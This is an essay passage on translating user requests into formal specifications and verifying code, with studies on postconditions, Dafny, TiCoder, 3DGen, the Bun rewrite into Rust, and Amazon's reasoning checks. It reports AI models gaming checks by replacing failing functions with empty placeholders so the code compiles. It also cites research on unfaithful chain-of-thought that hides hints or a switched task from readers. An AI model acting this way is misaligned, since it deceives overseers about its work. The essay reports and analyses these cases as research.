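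But the postcondition also accepts [4, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 3, 4], because neither line restricts the order of the result or how often a number appears in it. A function meant to remove duplicates could therefore satisfy the postcondition and still return duplicates.

The example comes from Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* They had GPT-4 write a postcondition for each meaning of the request. For the first meaning, it required the result to have as many different numbers as the original list, so the unchanged list also satisfies it. For the second, it wrote only the first of Lahiri's two lines, which an empty list also satisfies. These postconditions can distinguish [1, 2, 3, 4] from [1, 3, 4], but they can't show that a function is correct.

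### From tests to proofs

Lahiri calls the translation of a user's informal intent into checkable specifications "intent formalization". The specifications he has in mind range from single examples to complete descriptions:

| Kind of specification | Example | What a machine does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] must give [1, 3, 4] | Runs the function on that input |
| Code contract | The two conditions above, as assertions in Python | Checks them every time the function runs |
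| Logical contract | The same conditions in a language such as Dafny | Tries to prove them for every possible input |
| Domain-specific language | A full description of a message format | Generates the code from it |

A test covers only the inputs that somebody thought of. A code contract covers every input that occurs, but it reports an error only when the error happens, which may be while a customer is using the program. A proof covers all inputs before anyone uses the program.

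*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a short example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The method adds up the numbers from 1 to n:

```
method SumN(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  var i := 0;
  s := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2
  {
    i := i + 1;
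    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The postcondition follows the word "ensures". The two invariants are conditions that must hold before and after every pass through the loop, and the verifier has to prove three things about them. They hold at the start, when i and s are both 0. If they hold before a pass, they also hold after it, because s becomes

i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2

which is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i. And when the loop stops, i equals n, so the second invariant turns into the postcondition.

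The invariants are extra work for the programmer. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) calls writing such annotations the main bottleneck in developing verified software, and language models may relieve it. But Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, points out that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches what the user wants. If the user wanted the sum of only the even numbers, Dafny would still prove the method above correct.

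### Soundness and completeness

Lahiri judges a specification by whether it is sound, meaning it doesn't reject correct behavior, and complete, meaning it rejects incorrect behavior. Either property alone is trivial to achieve, since a specification that accepts everything is sound and one that rejects everything is complete.

To measure them, he uses a set of tests, each consisting of an input i and a correct output o. A specification is sound with respect to these tests if it accepts every pair (i, o). For completeness, software changes each correct output into wrong ones and counts how many the specification rejects:

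completeness = changed outputs rejected / all changed outputs

The two-line postcondition accepts the test in which [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4], so it is sound with respect to that test. If the changed outputs are [1, 2, 3, 4], [1, 3], [4, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 3, 4], the postcondition rejects the first two and accepts the others, so its completeness is 50%. It should have rejected [4, 3, 1] only if the user cares about order, which the measure can't determine. The result also depends on whether the changed outputs resemble mistakes that people and models really make.

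Lahiri shows what the measure can catch with a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny for a function that finds the common elements of two arrays, a and b. One part forbids repeated elements in the result. The other part, in logical notation, is

∀x (x ∈ result → (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b))

Expert reviewers had labeled this specification "strong". If a is [1, 2, 3] and b is [2, 3, 4], the result should be [2, 3], but the empty list also satisfies the specification. Nothing is in the empty list, so the "if" part is never true, and Dafny could prove that a function that always returns an empty list meets the specification. The formula for manual override during EMCON has the same gap.

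The remedy is an implication in both directions:

∀x (x ∈ result ↔ (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b))

The result must now include 2 and 3 because they are in both arrays, so the empty list fails. In the full evaluation, the automatic measures revealed three mislabeled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human reviewers had missed.

### Asking the user about examples

Only the user knows what the user wants, so a system may have to ask. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe TiCoder, which asks the user about examples. A language model writes several versions of a function and several tests, and software runs every test on every version. The user then judges whether a test is right, and the software discards the versions that disagree with that answer.

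TiCoder asks first about the test that divides the versions most evenly. If n₊ versions pass a test and n₋ fail it, the test's score is

min(n₊, n₋) / max(n₊, n₋)

With five versions, a test that splits them 2 to 3 scores 0.67, and a test on which they all agree scores 0. If the request is for the common elements of two lists, the user might see the question "Should [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2]?" Answering "no" rules out every version that keeps repeated elements, and the user doesn't have to read any code or logic.

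In a study, 15 programmers each did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. In every task, they were given five versions of a short function, four of which contained bugs that GPT-3.5 had produced. Participants evaluated the code correctly 40% of the time when they saw only the five versions, and 84% of the time when they first judged two tests as right or wrong. If they judged the tests correctly, the software discarded one or two versions. That would raise the success rate of a random guess from 20% to at most 33%, so the shorter list explains only part of the improvement. When they judged tests first, participants also reported less mental effort and took no longer.

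A third assistant left the output of each test blank for the participant to fill in. This gave 64%, which was not significantly better than 40%. One function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown that answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply it wrote 3. Such a mistake makes the software discard the correct version.

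The study had only 15 participants, and the researchers had chosen tests they knew would eliminate at least one faulty version. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but 9 of them worked in academia.

Fakhoury and colleagues also compared running tests with only showing them to a model. For two collections of short Python problems, they included in GPT-4's prompt the tests that would later grade its code. Its first attempt still failed on 19% of the problems in one collection and 30% in the other. Including a test in a prompt, like including a formula, doesn't guarantee that the model's output will satisfy it, but software that runs the test can reject every version that fails.

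### Postconditions that catch real bugs

Endres and colleagues tested generated postconditions on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects with the code before and after each repair. One faulty function was supposed to break text into lines no longer than a given width, but some lines came out too long. GPT-4 used the comment describing the function to write an assertion that no line exceeds the width, and the faulty version failed it.

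The postconditions caught 64 of 525 bugs, about one in eight. That figure combines GPT-4 and StarChat, an open model, with two prompts each and ten attempts per function. GPT-4's postconditions caught 47 bugs when the prompt included the faulty code and 35 when it included only the comments and surrounding context. Even so, the method caught many bugs that older tools missed. Daikon, which infers such conditions from running software, caught only three of the 101 bugs that the postconditions or another automatic tool had found, and two of its three conditions were wrong for other inputs.

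False alarms are a bigger problem than missed bugs. With the faulty code in the prompt, 73% of GPT-4's postconditions compiled, but only 39% compiled and passed all the tests on the repaired code, so nearly half of those that compiled were wrong. Endres and colleagues could discard the wrong ones because they had the repaired code. A developer looking for an unknown bug doesn't have repaired code, and would have to investigate each failure to find out whether the code or the postcondition was wrong.

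Asking a model to specify less of a function's behavior reduces errors, but the resulting specifications catch fewer bugs. On 164 short Python problems, 63% of GPT-4's postconditions were correct when it tried to describe everything a function should do, and the correct ones rejected 85% of faulty programs on average. When it described only one aspect of the function, 77% were correct, but the correct ones rejected only 52% of faulty programs on average. Newer models can probably do better on both measures.

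### Parsers for network messages

*3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) generates the program itself from the specification. Internet standards describe the layout of network messages in English and diagrams, and programmers who turn these into parsers (programs that read the messages) often introduce security holes. 3DGen instead uses GPT-4 to translate the standard into 3D, a small language for message formats. A tool called EverParse then turns the 3D description into C code, with a proof that the code accepts exactly the messages the description allows.

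As with LTL and PDDL, the proof doesn't cover the translation from English. For example, one field of an internet message holds a two-byte number with the more significant byte first. If the 3D description reverses the byte order, the verified parser will read 1,460 as 46,085.

The researchers tested the descriptions on messages that Wireshark, a program for analyzing network traffic, had labeled valid or invalid. GPT-4 produced a description that agreed with every label for only 9 of the 20 formats. For the other 11, Wireshark was more lenient than the standards. For instance, one standard requires the version number to be zero, but Wireshark accepts other values. Two of the researchers had to read the English standards to work out the right labels and correct them by hand. With the corrected labels, 3DGen produced at least one passing description for every format.

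Experts had written 3D descriptions by hand for seven formats. A solver compared these with 3DGen's descriptions, much as Spot compares LTL formulas, and revealed errors in three of the experts' descriptions. In two other cases, 3DGen's description agreed with Wireshark but left out a necessary restriction.

Lahiri includes DNS, TLS extensions and QUIC among the 20 formats, but none of them is on the paper's list. He co-wrote the TiCoder, postcondition and 3DGen studies, and he acknowledges that his article draws on his own group's work at Microsoft Research. The article makes a good case for that research program, but it isn't an independent review of the evidence.

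### Plain requests and specification documents

Many people program without writing checkable specifications. They describe what they want and accept the code with little or no review, a practice the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named "vibe coding". This is reasonable for a small game or a personal web page, because the user can see whether it works and a mistake does little harm. Users may also discover what they want only by trying a first version, in which case a careful specification written beforehand would have described the wrong program.

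Others write down the requirements first, but in ordinary language. GitHub's Spec Kit organizes work with AI coding tools around such requirements documents. Lahiri calls these documents uncheckable, though he grants that they make it easier to trace code back to a requirement.

An informal document can still settle what the user meant. The sentence "Remove every number that occurs more than once" resolves the ambiguity in the duplicates example as well as a postcondition does, and more people can read it. English can also express requirements that nobody knows how to formalize. Lahiri asks what a postcondition would mean for a machine learning pipeline, and notes that current results come mostly from short, self-contained functions.

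### Rewriting Bun in Rust

A much larger project seems at first to favor the informal approach. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. Translating Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days in May 2026, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the project's success.

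Much of the guidance was in ordinary language. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Other copies of Claude, instructed to assume the code was wrong, reviewed every change.

But none of the code worked when the first translation was finished. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which became the models' task list. Bun's existing tests were then used to check the new program, which was possible because they were written in TypeScript and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. They made more than a million checks on each of the three systems for which Sumner gives figures. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner adopted the new code only when every test passed on all six platforms,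 and he reports that nobody deleted or skipped any tests.

The project also had the old program as an exact description of what the new one should do. If the porting guide was unclear about a detail, a model could look at the Zig code.

Bun's success therefore counts against the view that large projects need logical contracts and proofs of correct behavior, since Sumner mentions none. But the project still relied on formal specifications in Lahiri's sense, which includes tests, and the Rust compiler enforces formal rules that exclude certain memory errors from most of the code. Sumner didn't attempt the translation without tests, so their exact contribution is unknown, but it is hard to see how he could have trusted a million new lines without them.

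The checks had gaps too. When Sumner told the models to get every part of the program to compile, the models replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. These compiled, just as an empty list satisfied the specification for common elements. Sumner stopped this by editing the plain-English prompt, which made up for the gap in the formal check.

The finished translation from Zig to Rust introduced 19 known bugs that the tests did not catch, all since fixed. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig always runs the code inside an `assert`, but Rust's `debug_assert!` removes it from the version that users get. That code registered a file for automatic reloading, so reloading sometimes failed for users but worked in the developers' version.

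Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by making the tool print its Bun version. Willison also quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concludes that Bun could now move to almost any language in "roughly a week or two". If so, Bun's tests may outlast any particular version of its code.

A new project has no old program or years of tests to check code against. A model can write tests from the user's request, but it may misread the request in the same way when it writes the tests and the code. If it takes "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each number, it will write a test that expects [1, 2, 3, 4], and its code will pass even if the user meant something else.

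## Whether people can check what the system took them to mean

If a model misreads a request and writes the same misreading into the tests, the tests can't reveal it. The user then needs another way to see how the model understood the request, preferably before the code runs. In this section, a system is opaque if nobody can see, before it acts, how it understood a request.

Checking how a system interpreted a request doesn't require understanding how the system works, so it is a narrower problem than the common complaint that nobody understands the numbers inside a language model. A travel agent can read a booking back to the customer, even though few people know how the agent's brain works. LUNAR allowed this kind of check, because anyone who knew its notation could read the query before the database ran it.

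A language model can offer the user four kinds of evidence about its reading. Suppose an assistant has decided that Torp, the distant airport, counts as Oslo. The traveler might see one of these invented examples:

| Kind of evidence | What the traveler sees |
|---|---|
| The model's explanation | I'll book the cheapest flight that gets you to Oslo before noon. |
| Its written reasoning | Airlines sell Torp as Oslo, and flights there are cheaper, so I'll include them. |
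| A formal translation | `cheapest(destination in {OSL, TRF}, arrival < 12:00)` |
| That translation in English | Book the cheapest flight with destination OSL or TRF and arrival before 12:00. |

The explanation leaves out the one decision the traveler would object to, which is the use of Torp airport. The written reasoning includes it, but only because the model happened to write it down. The formal translation has to include it because the search needs airport codes, but the traveler may not know that TRF is the code for Torp.

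### Explanations and written reasoning

A model's explanation of what it did is more text from the same model, and it can sound right without being accurate. Reasoning written before the answer seems more trustworthy because it can influence the answer. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025).

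Nobody can directly observe how a model reaches its answer, so researchers change the prompt or the model's written reasoning and see how the answer responds. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two early results. Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and the model could still reach the correct answer. Turpin and colleagues found that models used written reasoning to justify answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt.

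Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested reasoning models on questions with added hints. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention a hint that had changed the answer.

A model's stated reasoning can also be unfaithful without planted hints. Suppose one traveler asks a model whether flight A lands before flight B, and another asks whether B lands before A. If the model answers yes to both and gives a plausible argument each time, at least one argument is a rationalization. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looked for such contradictions and found that reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

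*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the reply the user sees. That is a reason to rely more on written reasoning than on explanations. But reasoning can seem faithful and still leave out a key factor, so researchers treat monitorability, roughly how much an observer can learn from the reasoning, as a separate property. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't necessarily improve as models get more capable.

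*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found a different problem when it tested whether models stayed faithful to source texts. Claude's reasoning often looked responsible even though it had replaced the assigned task with a safety evaluation. Someone reading the reasoning could not detect the switch without the original instruction. A traveler knows the original request and could notice such a switch, but only by reading the reasoning closely.

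These experiments have a general limitation. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that existing tests of faithfulness can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works inside. The results are good evidence that written reasoning can mislead, but they don't give a traveler the probability that a particular piece of reasoning is accurate.

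### Reading a specification

A formula has a fixed meaning, but people may not be able to work it out. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal logic specifications. None of the papers had tested this on anyone but its authors.

Siu and colleagues tested it with signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numbers and time limits to the operators of LTL. For example,

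G[470,491] (z < 1.69)

means that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. The 62 participants, some of whom knew formal methods, each judged 30 specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into the red team's agents, which never moved. For each specification, participants decided whether every plan that satisfied it would win, whether no plan could satisfy it, or whether it allowed a plan that would lose.

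Participants in the experiment correctly judged whether a specification was valid 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Average accuracy understates the problem, because participants usually recognized a valid specification but were usually wrong about one that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that some people looked for one winning plan and stopped there. Accepting a faulty specification is the more dangerous mistake when checking a robot's instructions, because the robot may then fail while following instructions a person approved.

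Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

But the task was harder than checking a translation. A traveler who reads "arrival before 12:00" can compare it with what they want without imagining every flight that would qualify. In an earlier study by Greenman and colleagues, people who had studied LTL tended to do well at turning formulas into English but made many mistakes turning English into formulas. Together, the two studies suggest that people can understand what a specification requires without recognizing everything it permits.

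That matters when LTL formulas are translated back into English, because people can read a faithful translation and still miss an unwanted consequence. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications to choose from, or adding examples of the behavior that a specification allows. Adding examples resembles asking programmers to approve tests, which helped them judge code.

### A query language for users

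Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, propose a formal language designed for users to read. Their system, Astrogator, is for Ansible, a language for managing remote computers. If a user asks to move a file, the request could become this query:

```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt"
          to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
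```

The word "remote" makes clear that both locations are on the remote computer, which an ordinary request often leaves open. When the researchers asked six models to copy a file between two paths, both meant to be on the remote computer, all six wrote code that copied it from the user's side instead.

The query also leaves out details that a user couldn't judge. For example, it can include "install numpy", and the software looks up the package's name on each operating system. A flight assistant built this way would show the traveler "Torp" instead of the airport code TRF.

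Once the user has approved the query, a language model writes the program and a verifier checks it. Let U be the set of programs the user would accept, and ⟦s⟧ the set of programs that satisfy the query s. If the query captures the request correctly but leaves some details open, then

U ⊆ ⟦s⟧

Every program the user would accept satisfies the query, but some programs the user would reject may satisfy it too. For instance, if the query doesn't specify who should own a new file, a program might give it to the wrong owner. The verifier therefore also lists anything a program does or assumes beyond the query, so the user can object.

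Councilman and colleagues tested the verifier on 1,260 programs that six models had written for 21 tasks. Only 334 of the programs were correct, partly because most of the models were small. The verifier accepted 83% of the correct programs and rejected 92% of the incorrect ones. Of the programs it accepted, 79.8% were correct.

Of the 70 incorrect programs that the verifier accepted, 49 were for a single task, copying a file on the remote computer. These programs again copied from the user's computer instead. The verifier accepted them because the result would be right if the file on the user's computer had the right contents. It listed this assumption, but nobody reviewed the assumptions in the experiment. The researchers expect that a user would easily spot such a mistake.

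That expectation is plausible but untested, because the evaluation didn't involve users. The researchers also wrote the queries by hand, so the results don't include errors in translating requests into queries.

Familiar wording could even make some mistakes more likely. Siu and colleagues describe research by Vinter and colleagues on computer scientists trained in Z, a specification language. When a specification referred to real-world things, the computer scientists tended to reason informally about those things instead of following the logic. A user may likewise read an English-like query as ordinary English and miss how its formal rules change the meaning.

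### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a system that checks a chatbot's answers against a formal version of a company's written policies. An, Bayless and colleagues describe these Automated Reasoning checks in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Language models first turn a policy document into logical rules. Experts can review the rules in logical notation, while other people can read them in structured English generated from fixed templates. Reviewers can also test the rules with sample questions and answers.

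*Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, describes a report for reviewers who don't know formal logic. The report links each rule to the statements in the original document that support it. Reviewers can then find the evidence for a rule, but they still have to judge whether the rule follows from it.

When the chatbot answers a question, three language models independently translate the question and answer into logic, as a premise P and a conclusion C. A solver compares the translations by meaning. The confidence score for a pair is

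confidence(P, C) = number of translations that imply "if P, then C" / number of translations

A translation that contradicts P doesn't count in the top line, because it would imply "if P, then C" for any C. By default, all three translations must agree. If they don't, the system returns two competing translations and a situation in which they differ. For a flight that must arrive before noon, that situation could be a landing at 12:30 in Oslo, when it is 11:30 in London. Most travelers would find it easier to judge whether that flight was acceptable than to compare two formulas.

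In an example based on an invented park policy, the solver catches an error that two Claude models miss. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that this isn't enough. The ordinary senior price is $35.75 with fees and tax, but the policy also lets visitors buy $15 of credit for $9. Using the credit reduces the senior discount but still lowers the total to about $35.34. The solver doesn't approve the chatbot's answer because it finds one case in which the visitor can enter and one in which the visitor can't. The Claude models worked through the same problem in English and approved the answer, with reasoning that An and colleagues call plausible but flawed.

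### Amazon's accuracy figures

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy". The closest figure in the paper is 99.4%, for a measure that An and colleagues call soundness:

soundness = 1 − wrong approvals / all decisions = 1 − 10 / 1,689 ≈ 99.4%

A system that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure. Amazon's system approved only 169 of 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. Overall, 42.4% of its decisions were right. Of the 179 answers it approved, 10 were wrong, or about 1 in 18. These are Amazon's own figures, from a test set that isn't public.

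An and colleagues defend this caution because the system is meant for businesses such as banks, where a wrong approval can do more harm than sending a correct answer to a person for review. This is reasonable, but the business has to pay for those reviews or for further attempts by the chatbot.

The main test used rules that no person had reviewed. In a smaller study of an airline's refund policy, after experts reviewed the rules, the system approved 45.5% of correct answers, up from 25.0%, and its wrong approvals fell from two to none. The study had only 62 cases, and the reviewers had used some of them while revising the rules.

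The review took several person-hours, partly because the policy was ambiguous. It offered refunds for delays of at least five hours but didn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway could claim one. The airline has to decide what its policy means, so a better translator can't settle that question.

### When the translations agree

Comparing translations catches some errors. In the main test, wrong approvals fell from 27 with a single translation to 10 with three, although correct approvals also fell, from 317 to 169. But agreement doesn't prove that a translation is right. Councilman and colleagues asked six models to copy a file, and all six made the same wrong choice, so comparing their programs would not have revealed the mistake.

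The models also share descriptions of the policy's variables, which AWS calls the most important factor in accurate translation. If a description wrongly defines arrival time by London's clock, all three models may give the same wrong time. In June 2026, Amazon added a tool that rewrites descriptions to make ambiguous translations less common, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). The tool should make the models' translations agree more often, but somebody still has to check that the new descriptions are right.

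The approval also covers only what the variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the system might approve it. The system will probably list the fake note among the parts it could not translate, but a person who reads only the verdict could miss the problem.

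### The reading and the reason for it

A formal record is most informative when software acts on it directly. If the flight search runs on the code TRF, the record shows which airport the software will search, whatever the model wrote in its explanation. But if the model writes a formula for the traveler to approve and then clicks through a website by itself, nothing guarantees that its clicks will follow the formula, so the formula is no more reliable than an explanation.

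*Lie to Me* similarly argues that translating a reasoning problem into symbols avoids the question of faithfulness for structured tasks, but doesn't work for open-ended tasks that nobody can translate. A search can use a formal record of an airport and a time, but a formal record of "plan a relaxing weekend in Oslo" would be much harder to write.

When such a record exists, it can help explain a failure. If the assistant books an afternoon flight and the record contains "arrival < 12:00", the translation included the time limit and the error came later. If the time limit is missing, the error occurred during or before translation.

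The record shows how the model interpreted the request, but not why. The traveler can't tell from the code TRF whether the model confused two airports, chose the lower price or was influenced by an airline's advertising. The traveler can correct this booking without knowing the reason, but predicting whether the model will choose Torp again is harder, and the model's written reasoning may not include the real cause.

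## The argument for a formal step between instruction and action

If a formal record shows how a model read a request, the traveler can correct the reading before the model books anything. The general case for putting such a record between instruction and action has five premises:

1. A language model's reading of a request varies with the wording, and nobody can see it before the model acts.
2. A formal expression has one meaning.
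3. A formal language can express whatever matters in the request.
4. Translating a request and checking the translation is more reliable than letting the model act directly.
5. Some program or person makes use of the fact that the translation is formal.

If all five are true, a system should translate an instruction into a formal language before acting on it.

### Dijkstra on programming in English

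The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra defended part of this argument long before language models existed. Some people wanted machines to take instructions in English or Dutch so that the machines would carry more of the burden. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1978), Dijkstra replied that the choice of interface also changes the total amount of work, because communicating across the interface is itself work, and a bad interface can make more of it for both sides. For example, a traveler can quickly fill in a form with boxes for the airport, the date and the latest arrival time. If the traveler types a sentence instead, the assistant may have to ask which airport and which time zone the traveler means, and the traveler has to answer.

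Dijkstra also argued that formal languages catch mistakes. Machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor runs, has almost no redundancy, so a mistake tends to produce a different program instead of an invalid one. Later programming languages had stricter rules, which turned many silly mistakes into error messages. English offers little such protection, and Dijkstra thought its "naturalness" came down to how easily people can use it to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

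Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as difficult to use as to make. He was wrong about the difficulty of using them for requests like writing an apology to a neighbor. His argument that formal notation helps prevent mistakes has held up better, but it supports having people write the formal text, whereas current proposals for a formal step usually have a model write it. A programmer who has to choose between < and ≤ notices the choice, but a traveler may never learn that an assistant made it for them. Models also tend to write expressions that are valid but have the wrong meaning, so no error message appears.

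### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make a much more ambitious case in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want powerful AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

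In the example of the robot and the wet floor, the world model would describe how the robot moves and how floors dry. The specification would forbid the robot from being in the kitchen while the floor is wet, and the verifier would check the robot's controller against both.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't replace such a guarantee, because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

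The comparison with engineering supports the case for theory better than the case for guarantees. Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers' models of bridges estimate how likely a bridge is to fail. Dalrymple and colleagues would also accept some probabilistic limits, but they want stronger assurance than tests and rough estimates provide.

### Inconsistent translations

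Some evidence supports the premise that a model's interpretation of a request can vary and be hidden. Rewording a request can change what the model does, though less than early measurements suggested, and the model's written reasoning may not show how it interpreted the request.

A model that reads English inconsistently may also translate it into formulas inconsistently. A formal step makes this variation easier to find, because a program can compare the formulas, but doesn't remove it.

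### Symbols that are still words

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most words for things in the world have "open texture". However carefully we define "cat", we could still be unsure whether some creature is one, such as an animal that looks like a cat and then grows to a gigantic size. He contrasted such words with mathematical concepts, whose definitions leave no gaps of this kind.

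In the formula ¬kitchen U dry, the operator U has an exact definition, but "kitchen" is still an English word until somebody grounds it. In an open-plan apartment, a programmer has to decide where the kitchen ends and whether the robot is in it when only its arm crosses the boundary. The formula then has one meaning, which may not be the one the speaker intended.

This problem is practical as well as philosophical. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that translates requirements into a version of linear temporal logic for finite traces. When the researchers applied it to driving laws, the main limitation was that the vocabulary lacked some basic propositions.

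Dalrymple and colleagues consider specifications in which logic supplies the structure and a neural network recognizes the concepts. A floor would then count as "dry" if the network classified it as dry, so any mistake in classifying the floor would also be a mistake about whether the robot may enter. Engineers can sometimes avoid specifying the concepts separately. For example, they can state what it means for a self-driving car as a whole to be safe, even if they can't define correct behavior for the part that identifies objects.

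Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool ruled out certain failures caused by bugs, but it did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

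Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model only has to be sound, not exact, to support a guarantee. A model is sound if everything it implies is true. Suppose a moisture sensor's reading may be off by up to five points. If a robot treats the floor as dry only when the reading is at least five points below the limit, it will sometimes wait too long, but it won't enter while the floor is wet.

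The margin of error has to be small enough to be useful. If the sensor's error had no limit, the robot could be safe only by staying out of the kitchen. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, calls the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible."

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that shows how errors in the world model accumulate. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that provably satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in the real world with a probability of at least

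(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Short runs followed by a new check are therefore much easier to guarantee than long ones.

Grounding is easier when the action takes place in software. A ticket is a ticket to Gardermoen because the reservation system records it under OSL, so the record largely determines the fact it represents. A robot's database, however, can list the kitchen floor as dry when it is wet.

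### Vague words and unstated defaults

Suppose the traveler adds "and keep the price reasonable". In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why a rule can't settle every such case in advance. His example is a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car.

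Hart also used the term "open texture", and he attributed the difficulty to lawmakers' limited foresight as well as to language. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of circumstances, so their own aims remain partly undecided. Someone who bans cars to keep a park quiet may never have considered whether quiet matters more than children's enjoyment of toy cars. Similarly, a traveler may not know how much avoiding a six-hour wait in Copenhagen is worth to them until they see both flights on the screen.

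A formal translation forces the decision early, which Hart described as settling a question "in advance, but also in the dark". If the assistant translates "reasonable" as

price ≤ 200

it will reject a direct flight for £205 and may book one for £195 with the six-hour wait.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought the problem extended to apparently clear cases. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller used a counterexample to argue that a rule's language alone could never determine a legal outcome. In it, local people put a working military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it doesn't disturb anyone's peace. A formula that bans vehicles would exclude the truck unless its writer had thought to exempt war memorials.

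Requests also depend on unstated defaults. The traveler doesn't write that the flight must not leave from Glasgow or that one ticket is enough. A planner uses only what is in its files, and many of the video-game testers' goals could not be expressed in those files.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague. Engineers can replace it with something measurable, but the measure may stop matching the concept once a system optimizes it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, if a company measures comfort by the number of connections, a planner that minimizes connections will select a 5 a.m. direct flight over a 10 a.m. flight with one short stop.

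They reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should optimize, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. They also expect AI to help, for instance by finding cases where two proposed specifications differ. An AI could do this for "reasonable" by showing the traveler the £205 and £195 flights.

Ammann doesn't think the approach is promising for building safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. She recommends it for areas with well-established science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. If she is right, a formal language can express some of what matters in a request, but how much depends heavily on the subject.

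### Mistakes that move to the translation

The obvious difficulty with the premise about reliability is that the same kind of model does the translating. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes a related complaint about guaranteed safe AI. Somebody still has to show that the world model in a proof matches the world, so people haven't removed the problem but only "moved it around a bit". A formal step also moves the risk of misunderstanding, from the action to the translation.

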